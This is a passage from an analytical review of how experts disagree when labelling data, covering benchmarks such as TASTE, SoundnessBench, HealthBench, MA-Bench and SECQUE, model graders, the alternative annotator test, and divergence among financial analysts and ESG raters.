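Most of these annotators were crowd workers. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the scores of nine professionals, three of them language-technology researchers and six from the IT industry, with an average of 6.4 years of experience. The experts had scored AI-generated business proposals based on patents for technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, market size, competitive advantage and whether the need was real. The researchers adapted a small language model from 2024 to each expert using a few scored proposals, then tested it on others, 438 in all. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

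The averages below count each expert equally. Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights to insert specific knowledge, whereas fine-tuning allows broader changes.

| Method | Average accuracy | Range across experts |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 16.1% | 2.3–33.8% |
| Examples in the prompt | 27.1% | 10.9–43.5% |
| Model editing | 29.4% | 20.3–38.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 33.3% | 21.5–45.9% |

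Small differences between methods mean little, because the percentages for one expert are only possible if the methods had different numbers of test scores. The figure for editing may also reflect the best number of edits for each expert, since it is higher than the average at any fixed number of edits, which peaked at 25.4%.

Without examples, the model matched one expert's judgments a third of the time and another's almost never. A single edit, based on one scored example, raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%. Accuracy peaked after six edits and then fluctuated. The average gain from a single edit ranged from 2.5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the example used.

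Adding an expert's stated criteria to the editing material lowered the model's accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. Adding their reasoning on example proposals as well still left accuracy below the original figure for seven. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of expert judgment is tacit, or that the experts rationalised their decisions when they filled in the questionnaire after scoring. The small model may also have made poor use of the long descriptions.

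About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. Lin and colleagues do not give the number of proposals, but it may have been very small, since all three figures are multiples of one-eighth. Taken at face value, the result makes the model's accuracy look better. If each score is a fresh draw from an expert's stable habits, even a perfect model of that expert would match between 38% and 61% of scores. However, the experts' scores never changed by more than a point, while the edited model was off by two or more in 41.6% of cases. The experts' instability does not explain these larger errors.

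With editing, accuracy averaged 33 to 36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4 to 10% for the other three criteria. Lin and colleagues argue that experts can judge the first three mainly from the proposal's text. That explanation fits market size poorly, because judging it usually takes outside knowledge. Accuracy for innovativeness was 4%, which is worse than random guessing on any scale with 20 points or fewer. The model was probably biased on that criterion, for instance by scoring too generously, and a simple correction might partly fix this.

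### Stereotypes, privacy and scarce labels

Critics worry that annotator models will stereotype people. If a model predicts that a woman of 60 will find a comment offensive because older women often do, it commits the ecological fallacy, which is inferring something about an individual from a group average. The findings of Orlikowski and colleagues support this worry. Demographic details improved predictions mainly for annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, with no consistent gain for common combinations. The model had used the details to identify individual annotators and had learned almost nothing about the groups.

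That is also the best reply to the objection, because it means developers can leave demographics out and lose little. Adding them to an annotator's identification number did not substantially improve predictions, although Orlikowski and colleagues cite one earlier study in which demographics helped and identification numbers made predictions worse. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can estimate a subgroup's overall opinion better than human annotators can, including members of the subgroup, partly because the models' estimates vary less. This might help someone who wants to know what bond analysts think on average, but it doesn't justify predicting what a particular analyst thinks.

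Jury learning still needs group labels, because users choose jurors by group. For experts, the groups would be specialties or schools of thought, which are less sensitive than race but may reveal an annotator's identity.

Privacy is harder to protect. If a model can identify an annotator from four ordinary attributes, so can a person who obtains the data. On a panel of nine professionals, a job title and years of experience might be enough. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning annotators about this and drawing on differential privacy, which adds noise so that nobody can recover one person's data. But an annotator model has to learn one person's habits, so stronger protection makes it less useful. There is almost no downside to replacing names with random numbers and dropping the demographics, but colleagues might still recognise an expert by an unusual opinion.

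A third objection is that most annotators provide too few labels to learn from. Annotators in the sarcasm data had about 29 training labels each. One answer, besides shared vectors, is to pool similar annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree and trains one model per group. This worked better than majority labels or one model per annotator, and took less computation. But pooling obscures how each member differs from the rest of the group, which may be what a user wants to know.

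Expert datasets usually have the opposite problem, with many labels from very few people. The three psychiatrists rated 360 replies each, and the HealthBench physicians averaged more than 300 judgments each. That may well be enough to model each of them, but models of three psychiatrists can't represent the whole profession.

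## Expert benchmarks that use agreed items, rubrics and model graders

Most expert benchmarks still rank systems by a single score, so their builders have to combine conflicting expert judgments into one number. Some keep only the items on which experts seem to agree. Others score each long answer by how many criteria it meets on a rubric written by experts. This scoring requires thousands of small judgments, which builders usually leave to a model grader. They then have to check the grader against experts who don't fully agree on those judgments either.

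### How TASTE got from 53% agreement to 77%

TASTE tests whether a model can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Baig and colleagues had a language model write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience. For each question, four of them scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then paired off, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it.

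The team measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of that conversation. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
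| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline improvement in agreement, from 53% to 68%, compares all preferences before discussion with only the confident ones afterwards. Over all preferences, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. It rose only among the confident ones, from 59% to 68%, and these made up less than a fifth of the total. That rise is only about one standard error, since each figure is based on fewer than 80 comparisons.

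The next filter kept a pair only if the confident researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. Because everyone used the same scale, the team could also pair proposals written for different questions, which gave many more pairs. Among these, the filter raised agreement from 64% to 79%. In all, 166 pairs passed, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances. That left 92 pairs covering 50 of the 135 proposals, with 77% agreement.

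The 77% is a rough figure. When the team chose at random which pairs to drop under the cap, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. In addition, for most pairs, the other side of the comparison combined scores from two people, each drawn separately from the researchers who had rated that proposal. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement. Without the four most common proposals, agreement on the remaining 52 pairs is about 70%.

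Each gold label is one confident researcher's preference rather than a vote among researchers. Two researchers supplied 71% of the 92 labels, one giving 38 and the other 27. On 16 pairs, most of the comparisons with other researchers favoured the opposite proposal, so a model that sided with those researchers would be marked wrong. Calling the items that remain after filtering "agreed" therefore overstates how much the researchers agreed.

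Unlike benchmarks that filter directly on agreement, TASTE filters only on the first researcher's own confidence and scores, so the other researchers' views remain a real test of the label. This test slightly overstates agreement because the team chose the filters after seeing how they affected agreement in the same data.

### What a top score of 60% means

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, and the worst of the 19 models did so in 41%. Because there were so few pairs, Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty at roughly 10 points either way, so even the top score is barely distinguishable from 50%. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would also be expected to score about 60%. That comparison is a little harsh, since models tend to make the same errors, and Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning.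 Still, the result is weak evidence that any of the models could do the task.

Most models did worse on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Fable 5 could see the question, it picked the researchers' choice in 31% of these pairs, compared with 69% of the pairs drawn from different questions. The models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although both they and the researchers were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models on the same-question pairs by 17 points. TASTE therefore partly measures whether a model follows one of the labelling rules.

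The comparison with people also needs care, because the 77% comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a partner, while each model worked alone. Before any filtering or discussion, the researchers scored almost as close to chance as the models did.

A benchmark can avoid these problems if research results can serve as the answer key. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed research problems. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding model ran them. The score depended on how well the resulting solution worked, and the human baseline for each problem was the best attempt among at least two experts. Claude Opus 5.5 beat that baseline. It was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing to reach the same result.

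This doesn't contradict TASTE, because choosing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from judging which problem is worth working on. It also requires problems whose solutions can be measured within a few days, which is too short to settle whether a proposal about the risks of future AI systems was a good idea.

### Better judgment or conformity?

People who discuss a disagreement may end up agreeing because one of them spots a mistake or because one gives in. Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A conversation can correct both problems. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems would behave or how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility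 and novelty differently. Ten minutes of talk gives neither researcher much reason to change their mind about these, so if these disagreements also disappeared, it would look like conformity.

Discussion can remove a disagreement from the data without persuading anyone. In one recorded conversation, one researcher preferred one of two proposals as a simple first step, while the other researcher found it unoriginal. They agreed to disagree, and their rankings hardly changed, but the first researcher now gave both proposals a 3. That researcher's preference could no longer enter the benchmark because of the rule requiring a gap of two points.

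The best evidence against conformity is that the team measured agreement with people outside the conversation, since partners who had merely given in to each other would have no reason to move closer to the other pair. Averaging the partners' scores from before the discussion gave 57% agreement, compared with 68% after it, which suggests that researchers learned something from hearing each other's reasons. The gap is again only about one standard error. The design also can't detect whether both pairs drifted towards the received opinion of their field, which might happen because they come from the same small field.

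Keeping both rounds of scores makes the question easier to study. A benchmark builder could count the changes that followed the correction of a specific error, such as a misread method, and treat them as improvements in judgment. Changes without a stated reason would be more suspect.

### Peer reviews with the middle removed

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) filtered much more data by reviewer agreement. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference whose reviewers rate how sound each paper's methods are. They kept papers whose reviewers were reasonably confident and gave similar soundness scores, so a paper with scores of 2, 3 and 4 would be excluded. They labeled papers with an average score of 3 or more "high soundness" and those with 2 or less "low soundness", and excluded the rest. A language model then extracted the research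 plan from each remaining paper, leaving out the results. After an accuracy check of the extracts, 1,099 proposals remained, 3% of the original submissions.

Twelve models judged whether each plan was sound. With an ordinary prompt, they approved on average 74.0% of the low-soundness plans and 91.8% of the high-soundness ones. When the prompt told them to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of the low-soundness plans and 36.2% of the high-soundness ones.

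Ho and colleagues describe the first result as optimism and the second as excessive caution. Averaged over the two classes, the models' accuracy was 59% with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one, where guessing gives 50%. The strict prompt therefore changed the models' threshold for accepting a plan, but their ability to tell good plans from bad ones stayed about the same. Individual models differed widely. GPT-5.4 was the best model under the ordinary prompt but rejected every plan under the strict one. All twelve models are now at least a generation old, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

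The reviewers had read the complete papers, while the models saw only the plans. Disappointing results may therefore have lowered the reviewers' opinion of the methods, even when the reviewers agreed with each other. To check this, the team had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. Measured against the researchers' labels, the models wrongly approved 64.8% of unsound plans, compared with 74.0% against the reviewers' labels. Only one researcher judged each plan, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed.

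Removing contested items helps because a mistake on a plan that every reviewer found weak is hard to excuse as a difference of opinion. However, the benchmark then covers only clear cases. Suppose 40 of 100 proposals divide experts evenly, and two models do equally well on the other 60. If one model recognises that the 40 are doubtful and the other confidently approves them all, they still get the same score on a benchmark built from the 60. Yet most of the difficult decisions for a conference or funder using such a model would come from proposals like the 40.

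A benchmark filtered to items experts agree on also makes the human baseline look better than experts are in ordinary work. This matters when a developer uses that baseline to decide whether a model can replace experts on all proposals, including contested ones.

### Splitting an answer into criteria

Rubrics let a benchmark keep difficult tasks without finding one correct answer to each. For HealthBench, the medical chatbot benchmark discussed earlier, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) worked with 262 physicians on 5,000 conversations. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply should or should not contain. They wrote 48,562 different criteria in all and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available for that conversation.

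Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation and reflect what one physician thought mattered there. To get a smaller set with broader support, the team also wrote 34 standard criteria for recurring situations, such as whether a reply to an emergency tells the user to get urgent care. They attached a standard criterion to a conversation only if most of the reviewing physicians agreed that it applied. The resulting subset, HealthBench Consensus, has 3,671 conversations. This method also filters by agreement, but it selects criteria rather than whole tasks, so a conversation can stay in even if physicians would disagree about much of the ideal reply.

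Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, used the same approach for military planning. A model reads ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and writes a mission analysis, which sets out the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Some of the reports are unconfirmed, and some of the figures conflict. Experts wrote 1,257 yes/no requirements for the ten crises, each worth 9, 5 or 2 points according to its importance. Some describe mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as a fact, and cost 5 or 9 points if the model makes them. The score is

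(points for requirements met − points for mistakes made) / total points for all requirements

The best of 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right, and its weighted score was 0.574. Models met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright but only 33% of those that a planner would have to infer. A comparison with one reference answer would have missed many of the failures, because at least 60% of them were omissions.

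Graders agree more easily on a yes/no criterion than on an overall grade, partly because someone has already settled the harder questions of what to include and how much it counts. Suppose a rubric has one requirement worth 9 points and two worth 5 each. A brief that meets only the first scores 9/19, or 0.47, and one that meets only the other two scores 10/19, or 0.53. If a second expert thought one of the 5-point requirements deserved only 2, the scores would be 0.56 and 0.44, and the first brief would rank higher. Two graders could agree on every yes/no judgment without noticing this disagreement about weights.

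TASTE suggests that disagreement about weights is common. About a fifth of its disagreements came from researchers who weighed the same qualities differently, and a rubric with fixed weights would have settled them all in advance in favour of whoever set the weights. Disagreement about which criteria to include is even harder to see, because when one physician writes the criteria for a conversation, the benchmark doesn't record whether a colleague would have written different ones.

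Benchmark builders could measure how much the choice of criteria matters by having two experts independently write rubrics for the same task, then scoring the same systems with both. If the systems rank in the same order under both rubrics, the choice matters little. This would take more work than checking the yes/no judgments, but it should be feasible on a sample of tasks.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't establish that a higher score means a better mission analysis, because their planners checked whether briefs met the requirements but did not rate the briefs as a whole. The study also has no human-written briefs, because a planning team would need a week or more to write each one.

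### Checking the grader against physicians

HealthBench used GPT-4.1 to grade whether each reply met each criterion. Arora and colleagues compared the model's grades with physicians' grades on the consensus criteria. Physicians agreed with each other on 55% to 75% of judgments, and the model agreed with them at about the same rate.

The grader's macro F1 was 0.709. This measure averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. If physicians marked 70% of criteria as met, a grader that always answered "met" would be right 70% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.41. The grader could not have scored near 1 because the physicians disagreed with each other so often, in part over cases with missing context.

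The grader may well be as good as another physician on a single judgment, but a benchmark adds up thousands of judgments, so it also matters whether the errors cancel. When many physicians share the work, one's strictness partly offsets another's leniency, whereas a single grader makes the same kinds of errors throughout. Suppose two chatbots each meet 60% of the criteria, and the grader wrongly passes a tenth of the unmet ones for the chatbot with the more confident style. That chatbot scores 64% instead of 60%, and a larger benchmark only makes its false lead look more certain.

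Evaluators can't detect this kind of bias from an overall agreement rate. They would need to compare the grader's errors between systems or regrade the answers with other models. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues regraded the answers with models from two other companies. Both were more lenient than the original grader by a roughly constant amount, but the rankings barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 between graders. No grader favoured models from its own company by more than 0.03 points. All three graders could still share a bias that planners don't have, so a human panel remains necessary.

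### Three ways to compare one grader with four planners

In MA-Bench's human check, four trained military planners independently judged 190 pairs of a brief and a requirement. They saw the same material as the grader, without the crisis documents. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, so they disagreed even about yes/no requirements that other experts had written to be as clear as possible.

On 26 of the 190, they split two against two. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues excluded these ties, and the grader, GPT-5.6, agreed with the majority on 78.0% of the other 164. Ties have no majority, but excluding them removes the hardest part of the test. If each tie counted as half right, the rate would be 74%.

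The team also made two comparisons that give the planners a figure of their own.

| Compared with | Grader's kappa | A planner's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The majority of all four planners, without ties | 0.54 | – |
| Each planner separately, on average | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| The majority of three planners, with the fourth held out | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The grader's 0.54 is not directly comparable to the 0.43 that planners reached with each other, because a majority is easier to match than an individual, as the earlier comparisons of human agreement with system scores showed. The last row compares the grader and a planner against the same target, and the planner does slightly better. With 190 judgments, a difference of 0.06 could easily be chance, so "about as good as a fifth planner" is a fair summary.

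The paper's abstract makes the same point by reporting that Fleiss' kappa barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.41, when the grader was added to the panel. This test is less sensitive than it seems, because six of the ten pairs among the five raters consist of two planners. Even if the grader's kappa with every planner had been only 0.30, the overall figure would have fallen only to about 0.37.

The team's rule for accepting a grader has the same weakness as the first row of the table. A grader had to reach an F1 of 0.80 on failed items, and its kappa with the planners' majority had to be at least as high as the planners' average kappa with one another. A typical planner would easily meet the kappa requirement. The team also used these 190 judgments to choose both the grader and the stricter of two prompts, so a new sample would probably give somewhat lower figures. Guerdan and colleagues' experiments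 with forced choices are another reason not to select a grader by how well it matches a majority.

The grader and the planners differed most over serious mistakes. On the 22 judgments about mistakes worth 9 points, the planners' majority found the mistake in 9% of cases and the grader in 45%, with a kappa of 0.21. The planners' notes suggest that the wording was confusing, because a "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake. The team corrected 13 such items before grading the benchmark, but the planners' judgments predate the correction, so they don't show how the grader handles the new wording. It would be worth having a second panel judge these items, since each mistake loses as many points as a missed requirement of the highest importance.

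### When experts prefer different reports

A grader can apply a rubric accurately and still give higher scores to reports that experts like less. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* using ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that answer questions by searching the scientific literature and writing a report. Its grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores how many expected points a report covers, how much of the report is relevant, and how well its citations support its claims. A language model also generates the list of expected points. The researchers had five experts, four of them in computer science, rank three reports at a time on the same question by overall preference. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes.

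The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of preferences, and the grader agreed with them on 51.6%. Ties were allowed, so guessing would probably do worse than 50%, but both figures are low given how long the experts had spent reading. The rank correlation between the grader's scores and the experts' preferences was 0.25 for individual reports and 0.40 for the systems' averages. When Hwang and colleagues kept only the comparisons on which experts agreed, the correlations rose to 0.36 and 0.60. Removing contested cases therefore makes the same grader look much better, and leaving out ties has a similar effect in MA-Bench.

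Agreement may be low because the grader misapplies its criteria or because the criteria leave out things the experts care about, and these problems need different fixes. A ranking by overall preference can't distinguish between them, so the experts also did the grader's tasks one at a time, flagging irrelevant passages, rating how well the report covered what they expected, and checking citations. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are useful for ranking systems, but that checking a particular criterion requires separate judgments on that criterion. They also found that the results depended on how well an annotator knew the specific subject, so "expert agreement" can vary even among people with doctorates in the same field.

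Their survey of similar benchmarks includes five, among them ScholarQA-CS2, that report both how often experts agree with each other and how often the grader agrees with the experts.

| Benchmark | Experts with each other | Grader with experts |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearchGym (Cohen's kappa) | 0.87 | 0.72 |

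The grader does worse than the experts in four of the five rows. Rates from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because the reports being compared may differ in quality much more in some benchmarks than in others. Within each row, though, the experts' rate is a reasonable target for the grader.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test checks whether a model could replace one of the annotators, without requiring a gold label. A sample of 50 to 100 items labelled by at least three people is often enough.

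The test sets aside one annotator at a time. For each item, it checks how well the annotator's label matches those of the remaining annotators, and does the same for the model's label. If the model matches at least as well, it wins the item; if the annotator matches at least as well, the annotator wins. When they match equally well, both win. Let ρ_model and ρ_human be the shares of items that each wins. The model beats this annotator if the data show, with statistical significance, that

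ρ_model > ρ_human − ε

The allowance ε reflects the time and money the model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because replacing experts saves more. The test repeats the comparison for every annotator, with a correction for multiple comparisons, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose a grader and a held-out planner give the same answer on 70 of 100 items. On the other 30, the planner is closer to the remaining three planners 18 times and the grader 12 times. If matching answers count as wins for both, the planner wins 88% of items and the grader 82%. With an allowance of 0.2, the results must show that the grader's true rate is no more than 20 points below the planner's. The observed gap is 6 points, with a standard error of about 5.4, so the grader passes. With an allowance of 0.1 it fails,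 because the true gap could easily be more than 10 points. Since the same labels can justify either replacing or keeping the planner, depending on the allowance, the researcher should fix the allowance before anyone sees the results.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models on ten datasets. They found that models could replace annotators on some tasks but not others, and that the result also depended on the prompt. The test improves on measuring agreement with a majority because it includes items on which annotators disagree and applies the same standard to the model and the person.

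The test is easier to pass when the experts disagree more, though. If a panel answered at random, a model that flipped a coin would match the remaining annotators as often as the held-out annotator does, and with enough items it would pass. In TASTE's first round, where researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, almost any model should pass given enough data. Passing means the model could stand in for a member of that panel, which is of little use if the panel's judgments are close to chance.

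## Why financial analysts reach different answers

Financial benchmarks often mix questions that have one right answer with questions that competent analysts answer differently. The table lists four common kinds of question, from most to least settled.

| Task | Example | What analysts can disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a figure | How much did 3M spend on capital investment in 2018? | Very little, if the company reports the figure |
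| Calculate a ratio | How many times do Nvidia's profits cover its interest? | Which profit and which interest to use |
| Value a company | What is this company worth? | Future growth, and the return investors need |
| Judge an outlook | Is this statement good news? | Which facts matter most |

*FinanceQA* (Mateega, Georgescu and Tang, 2025) uses the 3M question from an older benchmark to point out that a text search is often enough to look up a figure.

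Analysts can get different values for the same ratio because they define its inputs differently. *SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 565 questions about company filings, includes a question about how Nvidia's interest coverage changed between its 2023 and 2024 financial years. Interest coverage is earnings before interest and tax, divided by interest expense. The gold answer uses operating income for earnings, which gives 16.1 for 2023 and 128.3 for 2024. An analyst could instead add interest expense back to pre-tax income. That figure includes the interest Nvidia earned on its own cash, and the ratios become 17.0 and 132.6. A third analyst might use operating income but leave out the $1,353 million that Nvidia recorded in 2023 for a cancelled acquisition, because the cost won't recur. The 2023 ratio is then 21.3, and coverage grew sixfold instead of eightfold.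 All three calculations are arithmetically correct and use figures from the same page of the filing.

Outlooks leave the most room for disagreement. Analysts may agree on every fact in the chief executive's sentence about margins and European orders and still differ on whether the margins or the orders matter more.

### A valuation with two defensible answers

A simple way to value a company is to treat its cash flow as a payment that grows at a steady rate forever. If next year's cash flow is C, the growth rate is g and the discount rate r is the yearly return that investors require, the value is

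V = C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + … = C / (r − g)

as long as r is larger than g. Suppose next year's cash flow is 100. An analyst who uses a discount rate of 9% and growth of 2% divides 100 by 0.07 and gets about 1,430. Another uses 8% and 3% and gets 2,000. The analysts are only one percentage point apart on each rate, but the second valuation is 40% higher. If the whole company is on sale for 1,700, one of them would buy it and the other wouldn't.

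Two analysts' different valuations of the same company may both be defensible, because nobody can know how fast it will grow over the coming decades. The later share price wouldn't show which valuation was better, since it also reflects news that neither analyst could have known.

Some answers are still wrong. An analyst who adds the 2% to the 9% instead of subtracting it gets 909, which is a mistake whatever the analyst believes about the company. Growth of 5% forever is also hard to defend if the economy grows by 4%, because the company would eventually become larger than the economy.

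The two valuations average about 1,714, but using the average assumptions (8.5% and 2.5%) gives 1,667, so averaging doesn't produce a natural consensus. A benchmark builder could state both rates in the question, which leaves one right answer but tests only the arithmetic. To test whether a model chooses sensible rates, the builder would need a range of acceptable values, or experts who judge the model's reasons.

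### Six ratings of the same companies

Many investors rely on ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. Berg and colleagues explain that credit ratings agree more because creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, and because financial reporting standards have converged over a century. ESG performance has no comparable definition, and companies have wide discretion over what they report.

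"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" sorted the rating agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out where the ratings diverged, and estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. It then divided the differences between ratings among three sources.

| Source | Example | Share of the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying and another ignores it | 38% |
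| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Weight | One agency gives labour practices more weight than another does | 6% |

Using a common set of weights would therefore have removed very little of the disagreement. But the exact split depends on the method. In an alternative calculation, scope was as important as measurement.

Berg and colleagues regard differences in scope and weight as legitimate because investors care about different things. They call differences in measurement problematic because they think ratings should rest on facts that anyone can check. That seems too strict for their own example, in which one agency counts staff turnover and another counts lawsuits. Both counts may be correct, and the agencies may differ only on what good labour practice means. The 56% attributed to measurement probably combines errors with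 choices of definition, which the study can't separate because most agencies don't share their raw data.

Some of the divergence looks like bias. An agency that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in the others too, and this tendency explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. This may be because each analyst scores a company in every category, so a general impression of the company affects all its scores.

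### One dataset, 164 teams

The ESG agencies worked from different information, but researchers also reach different results from identical data. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 research teams 720 million trade records for a European share-index future, covering 2002 to 2018. Every team tested the same six hypotheses about how the market had changed, but chose its own measure and used it to estimate the average yearly change.

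One hypothesis concerned market efficiency, or how closely prices follow a random walk. The median estimate was a decline of 1.1% a year, but the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points. The teams' own standard errors, which cover only sampling error, imply a span of about 3.4 points. One team reported a rise of 74,491% a year. Estimates were closer together when the analysis required fewer decisions. For example, teams could calculate the share of trading done for clients more directly because the data recorded whether each trade was for a client.

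Menkveld and colleagues call this variation "erratic as opposed to erroneous", because no single method of analysis is right in an absolute sense. Their closer look at the teams' choices only partly supports this description. Teams that measured efficiency by comparing price movements over seconds and minutes tended to find a decline, while some of those that compared days with months found an improvement. Both findings could be true, since they describe different timescales.

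Some teams estimated a yearly trend by averaging short-term percentage changes, which looks more like a mistake than a reasonable choice. If a measure falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 100, the two changes are −50% and +100%, which average +25% even though the measure ended where it began.

The teams then revised their work in stages. First they received comments from two reviewers, then they read the five highest-rated papers, and finally they could change their estimates without supplying code. The spread of their estimates fell by 47.2% over the whole process. Some of this drop may be due to conformity, as with the researchers who discussed AI safety proposals for TASTE, because a team could adopt the result of a highly rated paper.

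Most teams also underestimated how far apart the estimates would be, so an expert who writes a benchmark's answer key alone may not realise that colleagues would write a different one.

### Experts who rate financial AI

Agreement can be very low when experts rate what a model has written about a company. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, Mohsin (2025) asked five models ten questions about each of 21 annual filings from seven large technology companies. The questions covered matters such as strategy and competitive position. Five experts rated the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy. Mohsin calculated Krippendorff's alpha separately for each model on each criterion. It ranged from −0.071 to 0.125, and 5 of the 25 values were below the chance level of zero.

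Mohsin attributes the disagreement to experts applying different internal standards. This is plausible for clarity, but experts should be able to settle most questions of factual accuracy by checking the filing, and alpha for accuracy still averaged only 0.04. The experts may have checked the facts carelessly, or the answers may have been too similar in quality for alpha to show agreement, since the models' overall average scores were all between 3.92 and 4.08.

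All 25 alpha values are consistent with a true alpha slightly above zero, so the negative ones don't mean that the experts held opposite views. Nearly all the averages Mohsin reports for individual experts are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that each expert gave a model one score per filing, not one per answer. With five experts and 21 filings, alpha then has a standard error of roughly 0.07 when agreement is close to chance.

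Calculating alpha within each model also hides the experts' agreement that Gemini's answers were the least concise. All five rated them that way, but they disagreed on the best model. If each expert's five averages are combined, GPT-4 ranks first for three experts, Claude for one and Gemini for one.

The same experts may agree much more when the task gives them fewer options. In *PRISM*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2025) had experts relabel part of FinAgentBench, which tests whether a system can find the documents and passages that answer a financial question. Three experts ranked five types of document, such as annual reports and earnings-call transcripts, by relevance. Cohen's kappa between pairs ranged from 0.73 to 0.83. Four experts also ranked the five most relevant passages out of a few hundred. Kappa was 0.65 for one pair and between 0.11 and 0.26 for the other five.

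Ng and colleagues point out that two experts can both find relevant material and still choose different passages. If 20 passages would serve equally well and each expert picks five, the two could accept all 20 and still have no picks in common. A response set, which records every passage an expert would accept, would show that they agree.

To reduce noise, Ng and colleagues built the answer key from the pair of experts who agreed most. That pair's kappa is 0.65, but the average over all six pairs is 0.27, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well another analyst would agree with the key.

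The researchers tested how much this choice mattered by building 16 alternative keys and rescoring 40 system configurations with each. The rankings were mostly stable. Their median rank correlation with the original was 0.97, and the same configuration came first under 15 of the 16 keys. However, its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 to 0.64 when one particular expert supplied all the passage labels. Close comparisons were also unreliable, and a DeepSeek model beat the best GPT-5 configuration under only nine of the 16 keys. The answer key can therefore separate systems that differ a lot, but it gives a poor idea of how well any of them would satisfy a particular analyst.

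### One answer key for several valid methods

Ben Yoash and colleagues told the three experts who wrote SECQUE's questions to make sure each could be answered objectively. They concede that some of the calculations have more than one correct method, which they call inherent to the field. The benchmark still has one reference answer per question, so a grader could mark a coverage ratio of 132.6 wrong because the answer key gives 128.3. Ben Yoash and colleagues suggest that future versions accept several correct answers, and they warn that scores may be less reliable on the 72 questions that ask for an analyst's insight.

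The researchers also removed disagreement when they checked the model grader. Financial experts scored 124 model-written answers as incorrect (0), partially correct (1) or correct (2). If the experts' scores were a mix of 1s and 2s, the final score was 2, even if only one expert had given a 2. If they were a mix of 0s and 1s, the final score was 0. The model grader scored each answer five times, and the researchers looked for the way of combining its scores that best matched the experts' final scores. With the best method, a single 2 was again enough for full marks. The researchers treat this as a finding about the grader, but it may only reflect the rule they had applied to the experts' scores.

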